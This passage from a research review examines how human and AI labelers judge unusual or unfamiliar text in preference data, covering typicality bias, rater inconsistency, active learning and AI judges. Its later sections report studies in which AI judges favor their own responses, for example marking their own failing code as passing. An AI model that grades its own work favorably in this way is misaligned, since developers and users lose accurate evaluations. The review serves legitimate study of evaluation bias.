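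*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) makes the broadest case for taste. The study took 1,471 stories from five earlier datasets and fitted a separate model to the choices of each of 101 readers, using 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability best predicted choices in the first group, who were mostly lay readers. Themes, rhythm and emotional variation mattered more in the second, who were mostly critics and professional writers. How predictable the text was to a language model mattered about equally in both groups. The method measures how much a feature matters, but not whether readers liked it.

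These results rule out pure guessing, because readers' choices are systematic. The choices may still contain errors, since a model can fit a consistent bias as easily as a consistent taste. The lay readers and the critics also mostly came from different datasets, so they read different stories by different models.

Whether a choice is an error depends partly on the question. In the companion study *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected written reasons from the trained writers and 131 lay judges. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". This objection is a matter of taste when judging quality, but it would be a mistake when judging style, because Wallace is known for very long sentences. Judges of style were shown a passage by the original author, which leaves less room for taste, so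 the poor agreement among lay judges on style probably reflects some difficulty with the task.

People can also judge by criteria that they do not endorse on reflection. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, one of the trained writers worried that they had chosen what was easier to read over "the more unique or something newer".

On balance, the disagreement about quality looks mostly like a difference in taste, while the disagreement about style looks at least partly like error. Whether a developer should count a disagreement as error depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes labels that apply the designers' judgment from labels that carry authority of their own. A company should count many of the general readers' choices as errors if it wants its model to write like a prize-winning novelist, but not if it wants the model to please the public.

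### Labels made up on the spot

Some labels may not reflect a settled view. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and often give a different answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers do this too. The researchers expect it to be most common when the content is unfamiliar, abstract or tied to contested values, because people then have to build a judgment from whatever the question brings to mind.

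Their evidence only partly supports that expectation. In PRISM, the dataset behind the example about South Africa's president, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged the content in 25 of these cases too bland for anyone to have a real preference. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the response could reasonably strike a person in different ways. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

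So most of the unstable scores were for very ordinary responses, which is a reason not to treat ordinary responses as a reliable baseline. *Consistency is Key* (2023) similarly found that annotators answered the same item inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. But the 44 cases include only inconsistent scores. Without knowing how often people scored greetings consistently, we can't tell whether they judged greetings less consistently than unusual responses.

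The second dataset, PluriHarms, asked 100 people to rate how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. Unfamiliar content could explain it equally well, since a person who knows nothing about reactors may not realize that the two requests amount to the same thing. The researchers did not ask what raters knew, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

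Raters who were more inconsistent than the median also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency was not just noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, but part of it may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may select for severe raters as well as careful ones. There was also no independent standard to show whether the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

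### What happens when an active learner picks the items?

Most research on active learning cannot detect any effect on labelers, because it uses datasets that people have already labeled and reveals each label when the algorithm selects that item. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) criticizes this practice, arguing that items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A few studies have tested this claim on classification tasks.

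In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005), two astrophysics PhD students marked the names of instruments, celestial objects, types of object and spectral features in 1,000 sentences from research abstracts. Because both students labeled every sentence, the researchers could sort the sentences by how strongly two models disagreed about them and see how the students' agreement changed. About 13.5% of the students' annotations failed to match over all 1,000 sentences, compared with about 16% in the 100 sentences that an active learner would pick first.

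The increase is real but modest, and part of it comes from the mix of items. The active learner picked more sentences containing spectral features, which the students failed to match on about a quarter of the time in both sets, far more than for any other category. This change in the mix accounts for nearly half of the increase, by a rough calculation from the published counts. Almost all the mismatches were about where a phrase begins and ends, so they are more like near-ties than like errors on unfamiliar content. Active learning was still worthwhile overall because it reached the same performance as random selection with 38.5% less labeled text.

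*Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) measured the effort annotators needed to identify tweets in which a person expresses two conflicting thoughts, which occur in about 4% of cases. Annotators took 12.0 seconds per example for random selection, 12.8 for examples with high entropy and 13.6 for examples that the model rated most likely to belong to the rare class. Two other selection rules took no longer than random selection. Annotators' difficulty ratings followed a similar order, but the largest gap between any two rules was only 0.14 standard deviations, so any extra strain from active selection was barely noticeable in this study.

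Labelers can agree much less on borderline items. In *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (2017), researchers labeled posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They started with clear examples and then let an active learner choose borderline ones. After 16 rounds, two of them relabeled 50 posts and agreed on 58%, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 (like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level). Nothing in the results suggests that either of them found the posts strange. Each person's own labeling had stayed stable over time, so they seem to have settled on different definitions of the category.

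The problem may grow as models improve. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied a method that removes test questions that are easy for a model. People agreed less about the remaining questions when the model was stronger. If the same is true of preference pairs, labelers would disagree more about a batch selected using a good reward model than about one selected using a weak reward model.

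All of these results concern agreement or effort rather than accuracy, and agreement is only loosely related even to difficulty. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) scored the difficulty of sentences in medical abstracts by how far crowd workers' annotations departed from a model's predictions. These scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with agreement among the workers.

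A study of office email is closer to the problem of unfamiliar responses, because the analysts were looking for unusual items and often lacked the information to judge them. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied ten analysts at a large financial company who screened outgoing email for possible leaks of confidential data. Privacy rules hid the body of each email and the contents of its attachments, so the analysts had to rely on subject lines, file names, sizes and details about the sender. Each analyst labeled 20 emails a day for eight days: 14 that the model rated most likely to be anomalous, 3 for which its predictions were uncertain and 3 chosen at random.

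When analysts labeled an email as anomalous, they tended to be less confident if the model was uncertain about it, and their confidence also varied more. Agreement among analysts who labeled the same emails generally declined over the eight days. Practice without feedback evidently did not improve agreement, although waning motivation may have contributed to the decline. On average, analysts rated their own skill at the task 4.6 out of 10.

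The email study does not separate the two difficulties either. The emails the model was uncertain about could be borderline or unfamiliar, and the missing information affected every email, including the ordinary ones. A second team with full access to the emails supplied correct answers for testing the models. But the study compared uncertain and high-risk emails by how confident the labelers were, which does not show how accurate they were.

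### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare the accuracy of people's preference labels on unusual and ordinary responses while holding the difference in quality within each pair constant. Without one, we can't tell whether people judge unusual responses less accurately, or by how much.

The experiment would need pairs in which one response is known to be better, such as two short proofs or programs of which only one is correct. Each response would have an ordinary version and an unusual one, for example one using a standard method and one using a rare method. Both versions would have the same length and, if incorrect, the same type of mistake. This gives four kinds of pair, because the correct and incorrect responses can each be ordinary or unusual.

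All four are necessary. A labeler who always picks the more familiar response would be right every time when only the correct response is ordinary and wrong every time when only the correct response is unusual. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of pair, their accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The separate figures would show whether labelers make more random errors on unusual responses or consistently favor one kind of response.

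The researchers would also vary the size of the mistake, from a fatal error to a minor flaw, to separate the effects of unfamiliarity and near-ties. If accuracy fell only on pairs with minor flaws, near-ties would be the problem, but if it also fell on unusual pairs with fatal errors, the problem would be unfamiliarity. Labelers should have separate buttons for "about equal" and "cannot tell", as they did in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment.

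A harder problem is that unusual responses may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. A rare proof method, for example, might be more difficult to follow even for people who know it. One solution is to recruit two groups of specialists, each trained in a method the other does not know, and have both judge the same set of proofs, some using each method. If each group were less accurate on the other's method than on its own, neither the difficulty of the proofs nor the general skill of the labelers could explain the difference.

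The experiment need not be large. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 290 labels per condition, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because labels from the same person or on the same pair are not independent. At 50 cents a label, testing all four kinds of pair for the larger fall would cost around $600, though specialists would charge much more.

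A final step would be to use an active selection rule to draw a batch from the same pool of pairs and compare it with a random batch. This would show how often the rule selects pairs that labelers get wrong, which matters as much for training as how badly labelers do on each pair.

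## Do people favor familiar text over better but unusual text?

Even without a direct test of labelers' accuracy, researchers can ask which way labelers tend to err. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people systematically prefer predictable text. They call this typicality bias and proposed it to explain why trained language models repeat themselves. For example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. If the hypothesis is right, this happens partly because labelers kept choosing the more familiar of two equally good answers.

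The hypothesis draws on older findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect), and they think something is more likely if it comes to mind easily (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and better (processing fluency). People are also less critical of information that fits what they already believe (schema congruity). These findings make a bias toward familiar text plausible in preference labels, but they don't show how large it is or whether it persists when people are paid to judge carefully.

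### A reward for being predictable

Zhang and colleagues write the bias as an extra term in the reward:

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε

Here r is the reward implied by labelers' choices, r_true is the actual quality of the response, and π_ref is the probability that a base model gives the response. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training on preferences. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a labeler compares two responses to the same prompt. If α is positive, labelers treat predictable text as better than it is, and if α is zero, predictability makes no difference.

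Estimating α requires pairs of responses of equal quality. The researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

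On this scale, a gap of 1 means that the tokens of one response are, on average, 2.7 times as probable as those of the other. Most pairs were closer than that, since the published odds ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.6. When one response was one standard deviation more typical than the other, it had the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. The gain of 17 to 19 percentage points that Zhang and colleagues report is the difference between being one standard deviation less typical (about 41%) and one standard deviation more typical. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

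### More labels, firmer errors

A bias of this size can change which response wins a vote. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that response A is better than response B by 0.3 but less typical by 1.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, unbiased labelers would choose A 57% of the time. With α at 0.57, labelers act as if the difference were 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27, and choose A only 43% of the time. If each labeler votes independently, the majority picks A with these probabilities:

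| Number of labelers | Unbiased | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 69% | 32% |
| 101 | 93% | 9% |

A researcher could not detect the problem from the votes, because unbiased labelers would also favor B by 57% to 43% if B were slightly better.

The example uses an unusually wide gap in typicality. The bias reverses a majority only if α times the gap is larger than the difference in quality. For a quality difference of 0.3, the gap has to exceed 0.53. If gaps follow a normal distribution with the HelpSteer standard deviation and are unrelated to quality, about one pair in five would have a gap that large. For a quality difference of 1, the gap has to exceed 1.75, and only about one pair in 500 would qualify.

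So a bias of this size would mostly decide near-ties, and would rarely make labelers reject a clearly better response. One reversed near-tie does little harm, but thousands in the same direction would teach the reward model that predictable text is better. The one-in-500 figure applies only to pairs like HelpSteer's. An algorithm that searches for unusual responses could find many more pairs with wide gaps.

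### From biased labels to repetitive models

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what happens when a language model trains on the biased reward. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the penalty for moving away from the starting point, which they take to be the base model. The model that achieves the maximum gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(r / β)

Substituting the biased reward turns part of the exponential into an extra power of π_ref:

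π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true / β)

Without bias, the exponent is 1, and only quality changes the base model's probabilities. With a positive α, the exponent is above 1, and probable responses gain probability relative to equally good but less probable ones. If the base model produces one joke four times as often as an equally good one, an exponent of 2 raises the ratio to 16 to 1, and an exponent of 3 to 64 to 1.

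A better reward model would not correct a bias toward familiar text, because the bias is in the labels. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this kind of bias, and that more preference data does not remove it.

The amount of sharpening to expect is less clear. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the α estimate of 0.57 comes from per-token averages. For a response of n tokens, an α measured per token gives an exponent of 1 + α/(nβ). With β at 0.1, the original formula gives an exponent of 6.7, while the corrected formula gives about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token answer, which is almost no sharpening. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) would raise these exponents. Still, the HelpSteer estimate is much better evidence for the direction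 of the effect than for the claim that typicality bias is a major cause of repetitive long answers.

Evidence from training also points to other causes. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) collected short stories from two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Zephyr's stories became 25% less surprising to an outside model after Zephyr learned to imitate example answers, before it saw any preference pairs. After preference training, they were 24% less surprising than at the start. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Preference training affected style somewhat, making the stories more familiar to each family's own final model, but it did not make them more predictable in general.

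Skobelev and colleagues compared four models' solutions to programming problems with human solutions. Before any extra training, some models gave less varied solutions than people and others gave more varied ones. Repetitive output is therefore weak evidence that labelers are biased, and the case for bias depends mainly on the labels.

### Was the predictable response simply better?

The HelpSteer test treats two responses with the same correctness rating as equally good, but helpfulness also depends on other qualities. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset's successor, reports that helpfulness in the original correlated at 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Correctness therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in helpfulness (0.85 squared). Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness, and a muddled answer is probably both less helpful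 and harder for a base model to predict. The regression did not control for coherence or length, so α may include a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The estimate could also be too low. If fluent text seems truer, the correctness ratings contain some of the bias. An unusual response rated 3 may have deserved a 4, and matching it with an ordinary response that deserved its 3 would hide part of the effect. The data cannot show which of these errors is larger.

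Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one under five smaller base models. Only two of these datasets, OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and HelpSteer2, rely entirely on human labels. The preferred response was more probable in 52% to 56% of TL;DR pairs and 56% to 61% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The lowest TL;DR figure is within sampling error of 50%. These counts do not adjust for quality, so they would exceed 50% if better responses were simply more predictable. HelpSteer2 has separate correctness ratings, and its helpfulness ratings follow them more closely (a correlation of 0.94), so repeating the matched test there would have been more informative.

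Improbable text tends to be worse, at least when language models write it. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ratings rose with the text's probability up to a point and then fell. The least probable continuations were nonsense, and the most probable ones repeated the prompt. But fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were past that point, so more probable text got better ratings for almost everything the model wrote. Labelers who preferred the more predictable of two GPT-2 samples would usually have been right.

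Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to create the pairs that a fair test needs, with two stories of similar quality, one less predictable than the other. They used Zephyr and tried three methods:

- **Asking for an improbable story.** The stories came out no less predictable, possibly because the model turned to stock dramatic material such as apocalypses and hidden rooms.
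- **Raising the sampling temperature**, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. This made the stories much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. One mentions a river on a map, then says that the river "hasn't existed for centuries" and asks why the map doesn't show it.
- **Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories.** The differences were small, and two of the four stories they read from the widest pairs had serious breaks in logic.

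The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. This is a tiny sample from a weak model, and some of the less predictable stories were good. But it shows how easily someone running a study could mistake readers' dislike of incoherence for a bias against unusual text.

The problem seems to be smaller among skilled writers. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual phrases. The researchers measured novelty by how rare the wording was in a collection of trillions of words. In stories by two open models, the writers were less likely to judge that a phrase fit its context if its wording was rarer. In stories from the *New Yorker*, rare wording made no difference. GPT-5 wrote one of the phrases they judged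 not to fit, describing a character who prays in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

The odds that a phrase counted as creative (original, sensible and right for the context) nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the novelty of its wording. About 91% of the phrases with the rarest wording did not count as creative, but that figure makes unusual wording look worse than it was, because the writers rarely called any phrase original (about 7% of ratings).

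At least some of the HelpSteer effect is therefore probably a preference for better text. The share is hard to estimate and will depend on who or what wrote the responses. The dataset dates from 2023, and stronger models may be able to write unusual text without losing coherence. If labelers also preferred predictable text in responses from such models, that would be better evidence of bias.

### When people choose the unusual

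Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary users prefer conventional writing, using 450 comparisons of creative writing from LMArena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two models. GPT-5 marked the original phrases in each text, and the text with more of them per word tended to win slightly more often (odds ratio 1.24, p = 0.054). Trained writers preferred originality more strongly (odds ratio 1.88), but they were comparing human passages with AI ones, so other differences between the two may have contributed.

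A strong typicality bias should have pushed the LMArena result the other way. The evidence is limited, because the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and GPT-5 and the writers agreed only moderately on which phrases were original. The comparison also adjusted for which models wrote the texts but not otherwise for quality. A conventional story with a few original phrases may still be very predictable overall, and readers may like both the originality and the predictability. So the LMArena result is compatible with a positive α on HelpSteer, but it counts against the broader idea that ordinary readers dislike novelty. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, however, lay raters gave lower creativity ratings to unusual stories, which supports that idea.

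### A grant competition

Some of the best evidence on how people judge unusual ideas comes from research funding. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a competition at a US medical school for research on endocrine diseases. They received 150 proposals of about six pages each and recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, some from outside the field, to evaluate them. Each evaluator rated 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought.

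A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. They measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

More novel proposals got lower scores. In a linear fit, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel one, about one standard deviation of all scores (2.6). Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and among conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher. Evaluators did not disagree more about novel proposals, so the lower scores look more like a shared bias than noise. Boudreau and colleagues conclude, as in the voting example above, that averaging more opinions cannot correct the lower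 scores.

We don't know whether the discount was a mistake, because the researchers had no way of knowing which projects would have succeeded. They randomized who read each proposal but could only measure its novelty, so they controlled for topic, the author's publications and citations, and features of the proposal such as its length. This left 689 ratings of roughly 50 proposals, so the estimate is less certain than one might expect from the number of ratings. They also say they cannot rule out that very novel projects are worse on average.

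Reviewers of finished research do not seem to mark down unusual work in the same way. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 8,005 conference papers with public reviews. Average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03 with some language models. Surprising papers were more likely to get very high ratings and to win awards. Reviewers also disagreed more about them, though the evidence for this varied with the language model. Researchers may hold back surprising papers with weak results, so those that reached reviewers may have been better than average. Reviewers could also see results, whereas the grant evaluators had to guess whether an idea would work.

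The grant experiment's most secure result is about expertise, because random assignment lets us interpret it causally. Evaluators whose own work was farthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. If evaluators simply preferred the familiar, those closest to the proposal would have scored it higher. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws. Evaluators marked down novel proposals by about the same amount whether or not they worked on similar topics.

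These results suggest that the direction of the error depends on why a response is unfamiliar. Labelers may underrate a response that departs from what everyone in a field expects, and overrate one from a field they don't know because they miss its flaws. All of the evaluators were medical researchers, so the knowledge gap between a specialist and an ordinary labeler will often be much wider than any in this experiment. The most overrated response would be a wrong answer on a specialist topic in fluent, conventional prose, since the labeler would be likely to miss the mistake and any typicality bias would raise the rating.

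## Do AI judges misjudge responses that are unfamiliar to them?

AI judges supply many of the labels in preference collection, including all the labels in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments. Familiarity is easier to measure for AI judges than for people, because a judge is a language model and its perplexity on a response directly measures how predictable the text is to the judge. Researchers can therefore check whether judges give lower scores to less predictable responses.

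A judge with no such bias could still be unreliable on unusual work. If it can't follow an unexpected argument in a proof, it may grade the proof too low or too high, even when the wording is predictable. The evidence on this comes mostly from comparing AI judges' grades with experts' grades.

### Low perplexity, high scores

The concern about predictable text grew out of research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own responses higher than people do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025, first released in 2024) had eight early chatbot models judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena) and compared their choices with votes by the site's visitors. GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. It agreed with visitors 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other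 one.

This gap may overstate the bias. GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its rivals, and visitors preferred its response in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's response was better in 95% of pairs and visitors picked the worse response 10% of the time. Then 68% of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that was always right would agree with only the other 32%.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favor their own responses because they find them predictable. They sorted the pairs by the difference in the judge's perplexity (lower for more predictable text) on the two responses, then compared how often the judge and the visitors chose each response. Four of the six models they could test this way (Koala, a Pythia model and two versions of Vicuna) leaned toward low-perplexity responses more strongly than visitors did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same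 whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, so they concluded that familiarity matters rather than authorship. They later added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all of which also leaned toward predictable text more than people did.

An unbiased judge can also pick the lower-perplexity response more often than visitors do if it is more accurate than they are. Suppose the lower-perplexity response is better in 70% of pairs. A visitor who is right 70% of the time picks it in 58% of pairs, and a judge that is right 90% of the time picks it in 66%. The early models were probably no more accurate than the visitors, so this explanation fits their results poorly, but it could account for part of the Llama 3 result.

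The larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers never tested their explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because OpenAI's models did not expose the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. In one of the GPT-4 choices they did examine, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by noting that it could not see physical objects, while people preferred a plain list from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Wataoka and colleagues considered both answers good, and found that GPT-4's self-preference often involved style rather than factual errors. If that is typical, the bias mostly affects choices between answers of similar quality, as typicality bias in people seems to.

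### Self-preference among equally predictable responses

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided relying on visitors' votes by using two tasks that a program can check. In IFEval, responses had to follow instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, the judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass each of a set of tests. Twelve models wrote responses, and the same twelve judged them.

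The measure of self-preference is a ratio. Among the requirements that a response actually fails, the researchers counted how often the judge marked them as met, and divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are some of the results for code:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
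|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 20% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52% | 51% | 1.0 |

GPT-5, the most accurate judge, had by far the largest ratio. This could be because strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find hard to catch. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the code by how often the twelve judges assessed it correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where GPT-5 caught all of its own failures. So the subtlety of its mistakes explains only part of the gap. Another plausible reason is that a model that misreads a programming problem when solving it will misread it the same way when judging the solution. That error would not come from a preference for familiar text.

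To test the perplexity explanation, the researchers sorted responses into quarters by how predictable they were to the judge. If predictability fully explained the effect, the ratio should fall to about 1 among responses with similar perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for HealthBench (a set of medical conversations), and 0.94 for IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own responses to be informative.

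The evidence against perplexity therefore comes mainly from code. Grouping responses into quarters also matches them only roughly, since a judge's own responses may still be the most predictable ones within a quarter. The analysis covered only the nine models with public weights, which again excluded GPT-5, the judge with the most self-preference.

Whether a judge recognizes its own work may matter more. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine judges to guess which responses they had written. For code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognized its own responses and 0.72 when it did not.

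More reasoning didn't reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference. Moving from its default setting to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. It made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were in its own favor.

Judges from different companies also made some of the same mistakes. When every response failed a requirement, the correct verdict was always "not met", so judges could agree more than chance would predict only by making the same errors. The largest judges from five model families did agree more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code.

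### The same answers in other languages

Translation changes how familiar a response is to an AI judge but not how good it is, so it comes close to the experiment that is missing for people. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. Judges had to pick the better of two answers, one correct and one incorrect. The content was the same in every language, so any change in accuracy came from the language. The seven judges included GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two models trained specifically for judging.

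When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was smallest for mathematics and engineering, and largest for subjects such as psychology, business and economics.

The researchers also paired an English answer with one in another language, and switched which of the two was correct to separate random error from a bias toward English. Most judges favored English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still chose the English answer too often in almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B tended to favor answers in the language of the question.

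Zhou and colleagues then asked whether this was just a bias toward low perplexity, since text in a widely used language is usually more predictable to a model. In the comparisons they illustrate, the correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Adding the language to the regression explained more of the variation, with an especially large gain for Yoruba and a much smaller one for Chinese.

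The researchers may have underestimated the role of perplexity, because it is hard to measure for short exam answers. A correct answer can look improbable only because the judge would have phrased it differently. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that any remaining noise would make language look more important than it is. The perplexity results also come from open models, so they do not show what drives GPT-5.1's choices.

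The Yoruba result still makes sense, because a judge that reads a language poorly will miss differences in content. The average probability of the words only roughly indicates when this happens. Perplexity measures the first of the three meanings of "unusual" described at the start (hard-to-predict wording), but the errors in Yoruba probably come more from the second (content outside the labeler's knowledge).

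### Does training make judges prefer predictable stories?

These studies all tested finished models, so they can't show where a preference for predictable text comes from. Preference training is an obvious possible source, since it uses labels from people who may have the same bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose work on how training changes a model's own stories is discussed above, also used the model from each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr as a judge.

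Each stage compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. Models fresh from pretraining can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They ended the prompt just before the letter of the better story and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Then they estimated how much the probability of choosing a story changed with its average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity), holding length constant. In this table, a negative number means that the judge favored the more predictable story:

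| Training stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After imitating example answers | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After preference training | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| After further reinforcement learning | −0.069 | (no such stage) |

The two stories in an average OLMo-2 pair differed by 0.40 in surprise per token, and at that difference the pretrained version favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points. All later training added only about half a point to this preference, and in Zephyr later training reduced it. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten story prompts. The data are compatible with later training adding up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

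This does not contradict the 2024 finding, because a judge may already have the preference before any of this training, as OLMo-2 apparently did. OLMo-2's preference was small, however. For two responses that differ by 0.6 in surprise per token, the HelpSteer estimate implies that people choose the more predictable one about 59% of the time. OLMo-2's figures imply that it does so about 53% to 54% of the time, although the texts and the models used to measure surprise were different.

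The researchers acknowledge that the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, and that later stages produce more predictable stories. A judge that preferred the later stories for any other reason would therefore appear to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage, OLMo-2's preference shrank to between −0.032 and +0.011. The models in both families have only 7 billion parameters, so the bound on the increase does not carry over to the much larger models that developers now use as judges.

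### Asking for the more creative story

Before interpreting these preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could do the task. They paired 60 stories with copies that had the words shuffled. A competent judge should almost always choose the intact story, and they required judges to do so at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
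|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretraining only | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, later stages | 97–98% | 47–48% |
| Zephyr, pretraining only | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after imitating answers | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but every judge with training beyond pretraining failed when asked which was more creative. Most of those that failed tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. The Zephyr model whose only training beyond pretraining was imitating example answers chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

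This is the opposite of a bias against unusual text. A developer who worries that judges penalize originality might well ask them to reward creativity, but in these small models that instruction made the labels much worse on scrambled text. On pairs of real stories, the judges' choices were less erratic, though the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

The judges also had trouble when asked which of two stories was better, one that answered the prompt or one written for a different prompt. They chose the right one only 50% to 70% of the time. Avoiding either kind of error doesn't require subtle literary judgment, so testing for them is an easy way to rule out an unsuitable judge. Stronger models would probably pass, but that would show only that they can tell a story from incoherent text.

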